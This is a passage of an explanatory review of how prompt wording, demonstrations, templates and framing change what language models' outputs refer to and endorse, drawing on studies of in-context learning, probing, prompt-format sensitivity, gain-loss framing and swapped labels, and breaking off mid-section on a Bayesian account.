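# How the wording of a prompt fixes what a language model's words refer to and what it talks about

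## In-context learning, referents and framing: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that uses the text it is given to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is. The text it is given, called the context, includes instructions, examples and earlier turns of a conversation as well as the latest question. The same question can get different answers in different contexts, sometimes because the answers are about different things.

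Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a small example of this in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). In ordinary text, "strawberry" is the name of a fruit. Suppose a prompt announces a new product called strawberry. Ideally, the model would take the word to mean the product from then on. To test whether models make this kind of switch, Park and colleagues gave everyday words arbitrary new neighbours on a grid. If the product is a tablet computer and the prompt ends with "Is strawberry good for children?", a sensible answer would mention screen time, whereas an answer about the fruit would mention vitamins and allergies.

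### From context to next word

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention weighs every earlier token for its relevance to the current one and mixes information from the heavily weighted tokens into the current vector. The program uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

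Attention brings information from the context into a model's representation of a word. Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. In a current model, "strawberry" also starts with a fixed vector, but after a few layers that vector can include information from "announced" and "tablet" earlier in the prompt.

The model's weights are the numbers that govern all these steps. Developers start with random weights and adjust them during training so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the training text. The weights normally stay fixed when people later use the model. After training, the model uses "strawberry" to mean the fruit unless the context supplies another meaning. This default is the word's pretrained meaning.

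### In-context learning

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its context, with no change to its weights. The term became standard after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model a prompt containing demonstrations, which are example inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 with the same weights got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as they chose to fit in. Brown and colleagues left it open whether the model was learning a new task from the demonstrations or recognising one from its training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still lists the mechanism as an open question.

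The strawberry prompt contains no demonstrations, so it doesn't count as in-context learning on a narrow reading of the term. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a wide reading, on which any use of earlier text to improve later predictions counts. Their first example is "hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->", where the pairs show that the task is translation into French. Another is a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The wide reading is more useful here because it covers both working out a task and working out what a word refers to.

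*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a way to picture the process, by treating the context as evidence about which concept is in play. Write x for the context, y for the output and c for a concept. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) · p(c | x), where the sum runs over the possible concepts c.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "strawberry" has two concepts, the fruit and the tablet, and training leaves odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the fruit. If a full launch notice is 500 times as likely to come before talk of the tablet as before talk of the fruit, the odds become 500 to 99 in favour of the tablet, a probability of about 83%. A weaker hint, only ten times as likely to come before talk of the tablet, would leave the fruit ahead at 99 to 10. On this picture, the pretrained meaning never goes away, and the context has to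 outweigh it. The formula describes how outputs should shift if the picture is right, but it doesn't require the model to carry out this calculation step by step.

### Base models and chat models

A model that has only had the training described so far is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given "Is strawberry good for children?" and nothing else, it may well produce more questions of the same kind, because such questions often come in lists. A base model also has no chat template (the fixed layout that marks who is speaking) and no special token for the end of its own turn (*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, 2026).

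Developers can still get answers from a model trained only to predict text by writing the prompt as a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version of this from 2021, in which the prompt opened with fourteen conversations where an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. To make a chat model, developers also change the weights, in a second phase called post-training. In one common method, people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights. Marks and colleagues hold that the resulting model still predicts text, but now predicts the next line of a particular character, the Assistant.

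A chat model's behaviour has two sources: the weights altered by chat training and the chat template around each request. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated them. He gave eight small open models, each in a base and a chat version, ten prompts that invite talk about oneself, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", ten times each. Another model then marked which replies contained a disclaimer like "I'm just an AI". Base models disclaimed in 12% of replies. Chat models did so in 36% when they received the prompt as plain text, and in 53% when it came in the chat template. The template also cut "I feel" replies from 15% to 1%. The rise from 36% to 53% is purely an effect of context, because the weights are the same, and users of chat products normally never see the template.

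### Four things a frame can fix

The chat template is one example of a frame, meaning any feature of the context that settles how to take a request. Demonstrations, definitions, assumptions, choice of wording and an assigned role can all be frames. A frame can settle four different things, and the question about strawberry will do for each of them:

- The task: "Translate into French: Is strawberry good for children?" calls for a French sentence and no advice.
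- The referent of a word, which is the thing the word stands for on that occasion: the launch notice makes "strawberry" stand for the tablet.
- The topic, or subject matter of the output: after three paragraphs on food allergies, the answer will probably stay with allergies.
- The view that the output endorses: "You are a dietitian who thinks children eat too much fruit" pushes the answer towards no.

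These can change separately. The allergy paragraphs change the topic while "strawberry" still refers to the fruit, and the dietitian's role can change the verdict while the task, referent and topic stay the same. A frame may also change several at once, as the launch notice does with the referent and the topic.

Keeping them separate matters most when outputs seem to conflict. Suppose a model answers yes in one conversation and no in another. If "strawberry" referred to the fruit in the first and the tablet in the second, the answers are compatible and the model has not been inconsistent. The referent may also exist only in a stipulated setting, such as a tablet that someone invented for the prompt.

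### Representations and probes

Outputs are indirect evidence of how a model has interpreted a word, so researchers also look inside the model. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for a word or statement at a given point in the text. In the strawberry case, the obvious candidate is the vector at "strawberry" in some middle layer. But "stands for" can mean several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four conditions: an internal state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later processing could use, and later processing may actually use it. For example, the brain of a rat in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a usable format, that does nothing to help the rat find food.

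Machine-learning researchers often require only the first condition, but others require more. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding, one of which is that the system uses the information to perform its task.

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's representations. For the word "strawberry", they would collect many prompts, half about the fruit and half about the tablet, and record the vector h at that word in each. They would then fit a rule of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are numbers learned in the fitting and g turns the result into a guess, "fruit" or "tablet". Finally, they would test the rule on new prompts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares the method to brain decoding, in which neuroscientists train a classifier on brain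 activity paired with known stimuli and then use it to identify the stimulus from new activity.

High probe accuracy shows that the vectors carry information that separates the two sets of prompts, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, such as business vocabulary. A complicated probe may learn the distinction itself instead of reading it from the vectors, so researchers also train it on random labels and check that it then does much worse. Even when the vectors do encode the property, later layers may not use it.

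Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can represent information that doesn't help with their task. They trained small networks, of a kind older than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. A probe could still tell past from present in the networks' representations 78% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probe was about equally accurate on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the starting vectors were random.

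The gap can appear even at the last step, when a program picks an answer from the model's scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small numerical example, which can be adapted to the word "strawberry". Suppose the score for "fruit" is always 0, and the score for "tablet" is −2 when the context is about the fruit and −1 when it is about the tablet. The "tablet" score is enough to identify the context with certainty. But 0 is the higher score in both cases, so a program that picks the top-scoring answer prints "fruit" every time.

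To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. They can delete the component that the probe reads from h, or swap in the component from a different prompt, and see whether the output changes. If a swap from a tablet prompt into a fruit prompt turns the answer towards screen time, the model was using that component. A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Maczan's study has both correlational and interventional evidence. A probe could detect the disclaiming manner from the models' internal numbers, which on its own is a correlation. He then computed the average difference between disclaiming and non-disclaiming states in three of the chat models and added it during generation without the template. Disclaimers rose from 28% to 50%, from 33% to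 53% and from 52% to 75%. As a control, he tried random changes of the same size in the models with the template on. These had little effect in two models but lowered disclaimers by 25 points in the third, for reasons he could not explain, so the evidence for that model is weaker. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call information "inert" when a model carries it but does not use it in a given context.

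### Reference and belief

Two philosophical questions remain even when the experiments give clear results. The first is whether a model's words refer to things. After the launch notice, a model may print "strawberry has good parental controls", and readers will take "strawberry" to mean the tablet. The word may already refer to the tablet when the model produces it, or it may do so only because people read it that way. Philosophers disagree about what ties any word to its referent. Some point to the word's causal history and others to its role in reasoning, and the answer for models depends partly on who is right.

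The second question is whether a model's stated views, the claims it endorses in its output, are beliefs. If a model produces "strawberry is bad for children" in one role and the opposite in another, it is not obvious whether either sentence reports a belief or, if one does, whose belief it is. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to credit the underlying model with beliefs, but sensible to credit the Assistant with them, as readers do with a character in a story.

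Fluent answers don't settle whether a language model is intelligent. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up replies its makers had written in advance. Most philosophers would deny that such a machine is intelligent. But Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that a model cannot have a given mental capacity because it only predicts the next token. They compare this to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings.

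## The same request in different words

"Is strawberry good for children?" and "Can kids eat strawberries?" make the same request, so a model should give the same verdict on both, but sometimes it doesn't. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they attribute a changed answer to a frame. If a frame changes answers no more than a neutral rewording does, and no more consistently in one direction, there is no reason to think the frame had an effect.

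### Separators, capitals and spaces

The best-known early measurements used changes so small that the words stayed the same. Prompts with demonstrations usually follow a layout, such as "Passage: ... Answer: ...". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules that generate other plausible layouts by changing the separator after each label, the capital letters, the spacing or the numbering of options. They held the instruction and the demonstrations fixed. Their tool, FormatSpread, tries a sample of layouts p₁ to pₙ on a task and reports the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst:

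spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ)

The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on open models of the time, Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes and two versions of Falcon-7B. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and on LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76. Gaps remained large with larger models, more demonstrations and extra training on following instructions. A search of 320 layouts for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Testing more layouts can widen the gap but never narrow it, so the fair comparison is with LLaMA-2-70B, which had a median gap of 17.1 points over 320 layouts.

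On one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. No layout was good in general. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one layout, the other model won by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time.

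### Correct answers that score as wrong

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. When they required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, 24% of single changes to a layout moved accuracy by five points or more. When they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead, only 11% did.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that the two kinds of scoring create most of the apparent sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and the other three call for a written answer (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA).

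Researchers often use log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write a reply. One of the twelve templates requires a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give almost all its probability to "I" as the first token. If the program compares "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that point, only tiny probabilities are left for them, and the most probable letter may not be the one the model would have gone on to write.

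Written answers raise a different problem, because their scores depend on how they are worded. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about stories, usually scored with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. If P is the shared fraction of the model's words and R the shared fraction of the reference's words, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only "years" matches, so P and R are both 1/2 and the answer gets 0.5. "Half a century" is also right, but it shares no words with the reference and gets 0. A template that leads the model to write "half a century" therefore looks worse than one that leads it to write "50 years", although the two answers mean the same thing. Some of the templates encourage this kind of variation. For example, one imitates a crime story and another includes a request to whisper the reply.

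To remove these effects, Hua and colleagues gave each written answer to a judge, another language model that decides whether it means the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had run from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (They also give the range of the judged scores as 17 points. That can't be right, since twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation above 3.)

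The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Fixed-rule scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
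| NarrativeQA | LLaMA-3.1 and three closed models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is a useful check because its fixed rules already treat equivalent expressions as equal, and the judge made no difference there. The improvement also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. But the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA means the ranking of those four models still depended a good deal on the template.

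A judge is also a language model, so its verdicts could depend on how its instructions are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this by giving judges two equivalent sets of instructions for picking the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini favoured the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and picking the better response leaves more room for doubt than matching an answer to a reference. Hua and colleagues also had three people mark 3,600 of the answers, and the judge agreed closely with them except on NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate.

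### Stable averages, unstable answers

The human marks also show something that the averages hide. For each benchmark, the annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. Random sampling can't explain this, because Hua and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token every time. (On MATH, part of the cause may be that the demonstrations changed along with the template.)

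A model can get the same average score with two wordings of a prompt while answering individual questions differently. For example, it can score 80 out of 100 with each wording but differ on 20 questions, if it gets ten right only with the first and another ten right only with the second. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found this pattern in four models from two families. Wordings that helped on some questions hurt on others, and this interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on single examples. Hardly any template was best or worst throughout. So the low variance that Hua and colleagues report is reassuring for someone comparing models on a benchmark, but less so for someone who asks one question once.

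Other recent studies report that rewording lowers accuracy, and some are open to the scoring objection. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model rewrite about 600 science questions and another answer both versions. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 10 points on the rewritten questions. The scoring accepted only an exact letter, but both versions required the same format, so strict matching alone shouldn't produce a gap. The rewriting is a bigger worry, because Navarro Carranza checked by hand and found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information, which makes them different questions.

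*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives a medical example of both kinds of failure. The prompt described a smoker with a chronic cough and asked for the diagnosis under the label "answer". When the vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the right lung disease but labelled it "My answer is", which is only a formatting error. When the sentence order was changed, it gave the wrong disease. The models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old.

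*FramingQA* (2026) reports that open models with up to 70 billion weights can answer questions in law, medicine and finance with moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency across versions of the same question. The versions include slanted wordings as well as neutral ones, so the result doesn't measure the effect of neutral rewording alone.

### Telling framing from noise

*More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes prompt sensitivity, where answers are merely inconsistent, from framing, where a particular wording pushes them in one direction. Answers can be inconsistent because the model samples its tokens at random, which can produce different answers to an identical prompt, or because a neutral rewording changes them. An experiment has to rule out both causes to show framing.

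*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt in a logically equivalent way raised the rate of choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. The difference is far too big to come from random sampling, but the study used only one wording of each prompt, so an incidental feature of one of them, rather than the framing, might have caused it.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. Its 240 scenarios covered decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law, and stated the same odds as a gain ("80% chance of success") or a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were asked whether they recommended the action and had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Hua and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the test compared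 one stated recommendation with another and needed no reference answer.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, two runs of the same wording gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a gain run and a loss run.

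That comparison rules out random sampling as the cause of the changes, but not neutral rewording, because the 7.1% comes from repeating one wording exactly. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In the main experiment, 1,301 of the 2,153 changes went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes therefore moved towards caution under the loss wording, whereas neutral rewordings should push answers both ways.

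Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and decide on the underlying odds cut the disagreement from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut it to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. This is to be expected, since the gain and loss prompts then contain nearly the same text.

### Gains, losses and people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made gain-loss framing famous in 1981. In their problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme saves 200 for certain while the other is a gamble on saving everyone. People tend to choose the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths (400 die for certain).

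In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave four problems of this type to six models and 198 students. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, received every problem in both wordings and had to answer with a single letter. The models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Among students who read little or no extra information before choosing, the gap was 19 points (69% against 49%).

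The human figure is hard to interpret. Students always saw two gain problems first and then two loss problems on other topics, so order and topic may explain some of the gap. Every model had a gap of at least 23 points on the same four problems, but the 95% interval around the students' figure runs from 8 to 30 points, so the least affected model may be no more affected than people are. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses a human baseline of about 50 points for the framing effect, and compared with that figure, several of the six models do not seem unusually affected.

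Chandramouli and Gernand also reworded four of the problems twice while keeping the frame the same. Across the three versions, the gap varied by 7 points in the steadiest model and by 50 in the least steady. So neutral rewording also changes the measured framing effect, and an estimate from one wording may be far off.

When the models could read up to four cards with details about the options, such as costs and worst cases, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so a smaller gap may reflect new reasons to play safe rather than less sensitivity to wording. Nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the "400 people will die" version of the disease problem. The two versions of that problem may not be equivalent, because "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.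 A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 are saved, in which case the loss wording changes the facts as well as the emphasis.

The evidence is less clear for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and found that gain-loss framing had almost no effect on reasoning models but affected conversational models more than people. But its loss versions turned a chance to win $100 into a chance to lose $100, so it tested whether choices reverse when the stakes do, rather than whether they change when one outcome is described in two ways. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, where the odds stayed the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases.

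Some models may also produce the framing effect because they recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found almost no framing effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B until the prompt named the experiment. Without the name, the model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings. It may have learned from its training text what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and produced that result when the prompt named one.

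Emphasis also affects responses to prompts that aren't about gambles. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families judged the severity of a news item differently when its Chinese headline had a different slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms moved the stated views of seven open models towards the side that uses those terms. But besides shifting emphasis, a loaded term is a clue to what the user believes.

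## Examples that can be read in more than one way

A prompt can set a task through demonstrations alone. Suppose one labels several enthusiastic film reviews 1 and several complaints about restaurants 0, then ends with an enthusiastic restaurant review. The answer is 1 if the label records whether the reviewer was pleased, and 0 if it records whether the review is about a film. Both rules fit every demonstration, so the demonstrations can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than the other.

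### Which rule a model takes up

To find out which rule OpenAI's GPT-3 models would follow, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of this kind on purpose. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight with each label. Two features of the text, h₁ and h₂, both predicted the label y of every demonstration x:

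y = h₁(x) = h₂(x)

They then tested the models on 1,200 items where the two features disagree, such as pleased restaurant customers and disappointed film-goers. Each answer agrees with exactly one feature, so the shares that agree with h₁ and h₂ add up to 100%, and a model that favored neither feature would score 50% on each. The labels were the digits 0 and 1, which give no hint about the rule.

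The two models were davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the first feature in each pair.

| Competing features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment or topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, or genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
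| Answer to a yes/no question, or the question's first word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic, or its length | 36.6% | 45.9% |

Both models almost ignored punctuation when they could use sentiment instead. On pairs of sentences, the base model mostly relied on genre, while the instruction-trained model mostly relied on the relation the dataset's makers intended. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model had a strong preference.

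They also tried four ways to get the models to use the neglected feature: stating the rule in an instruction, replacing the digits with meaningful label words (together with a short question such as "Source?"), adding an explanation to each demonstration, and swapping half the demonstrations for ones that only the intended rule fits. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 then answered by topic or by punctuation instead of by sentiment.

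| Change to the prompt | Answers by topic | Answers by punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Instruction | 98.9% | about 15% |
| Label words | 99.5% | 3.4% |
| Explanations | 73.6% | 49.5% |
| Eight unambiguous demonstrations | 99.3% | 2.0% |

The model was easy to switch from sentiment to topic but very hard to switch to punctuation. Even when half the demonstrations contradicted the sentiment rule and all 16 fitted the punctuation rule, 98% of its answers followed sentiment. Si and colleagues found similar resistance with other features that have little to do with meaning, such as length and word overlap between two sentences, though they suspect that models have trouble recognising overlap at all.

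The base model, davinci, responded differently to instructions. Telling it to label by topic lowered its topic answers from 43.9% to 22.4%, whereas using the words "movie" and "other" as labels raised them to 99.0%. For a base model, an instruction is more text to continue, but the label words still show what kind of word comes next.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models, but *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) looked at a related question. It compared demonstrations that fitted several plausible rules with demonstrations that fitted only one, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. With the same template and number of demonstrations, accuracy was higher when the demonstrations fitted only one rule, and the gap generally grew as their number rose from two to eight. However, the scoring counted only one rule as right, so some of the errors may come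 from a model consistently following another rule that fitted just as well.

*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested models on example categories that either colour or shape could define. People generally assume that shape is the defining feature. Which feature the models favoured depended on whether the examples were images or text, and in text they favoured whichever one the description named first. The order of two adjectives, which a prompt writer would regard as neutral, can therefore change which task the model does.

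### Why examples never settle the rule

A prompt writer can always add a demonstration that separates sentiment from topic, but no finite set of demonstrations can rule out every alternative, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an invented colour word. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines something as "grue" if it is green before a time t or blue after it. Every green emerald found before t is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds after t.

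Everyone expects emeralds to be green, so people must have some way of telling which words to carry over to new cases. Goodman called those words "projectible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents the need to distinguish them from other words as the lesson of the puzzle. It is harder to say what makes a word projectible. Goodman concluded, rather pessimistically, that "green" is projectible only because it is entrenched in our practices of classifying things, which may be an accident of history. People still propose solutions, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that a real one would have to work for scientific models in general as well as for "grue".

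Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, raised a related problem about meaning, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything they have done fits addition, but it also fits "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone is asked for 68 plus 57 and says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about them makes 125 the right answer, since 5 would have been right if by "plus" they had always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum they have done before but gives 5 here. Appealing to their disposition to add raises the same question, because their past sums also fit a disposition to "quadd". Kripke's own answer was that a community of speakers corrects people who go wrong. Barman and colleagues point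 out that a model taking a benchmark has no such community, only a fixed record of past judgements.

They also report that models trained on addition add numbers of the lengths they trained on almost perfectly, but their accuracy drops sharply on longer ones. Kripke's argument doesn't depend on this practical limit, because even a model that got every sum right would have produced only finitely many sums, which would also fit some strange rule other than addition.

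For prompts, the argument implies that a model's own biases always affect how it interprets the demonstrations. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the model strongly favoured sentiment, which is useful if the user wants sentiment. If the user wants topic, the model's answer doesn't match what they intended, but nothing in the demonstrations would show the mistake.

### Random labels and swapped labels

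At least one sensible rule fitted every label in those prompts. Other researchers have changed the labels to see whether models learn from the new ones or rely on what the labels meant in pretraining.

The best-known result is that wrong labels in demonstrations hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, each used in two ways. The models were given 16 demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the permitted ones. Across 26 datasets, scores typically fell by no more than five points compared with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The largest exception was a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news sentences.

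Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. With the labels removed, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly show what kind of text to expect, which answers are allowed and what format to use, and that the model has already learned in training which texts go with "positive". Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from demonstrations or recognised old ones, and this result favours recognition.

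A year later, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the opposite in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the swap should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels on more than three quarters of the items. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%.

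Swapping all the labels gives the demonstrations a consistent alternative to the ordinary meaning, whereas randomising them does not, because when there are two labels about half of the random ones are still correct. The models also differed. The largest one that Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues count as a small model because it never followed the swap. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although "models ignore labels" was too broad a summary of the first.

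Instruction training mattered as well as size. With swapped labels, the base versions of Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. Instruction training also improved performance when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". So it seems to have helped models learn new labels while making them rely more on the ordinary meanings of familiar ones.

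Later studies disagree about smaller models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that demonstrations can't make models of this size reverse a label's meaning. The main figure, an "override rate" of zero, is no evidence for this, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures are more useful. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 90.4% right with no demonstrations and 47.4% with eight demonstrations that had swapped labels. That is close to chance, but accuracy was still falling. One swapped demonstration lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so eight may have been too few to reverse the labels' meaning.

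*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels on some tasks, including two models with just over a billion weights whose designs partly or wholly replace attention. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of demonstrations tried. Together, these results suggest that demonstrations can reverse a label's meaning, but that the meaning learned in pretraining makes this slow.

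Identical labels can also mislead a model. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six base models with up to 8 billion weights to label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". Random labels did little harm, as in the earlier work. But when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model labelled 42% of dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

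### Demonstrations as evidence about a concept

The Bayesian picture from earlier, in which the context x is evidence about a concept c, could explain all these results together. Here the concepts are tasks, such as "label by sentiment" or "label by sentiment, with the labels swapped".

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why training on ordinary text would produce this behaviour. Documents follow a consistent pattern, as when a short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its opening lines, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a latent concept.

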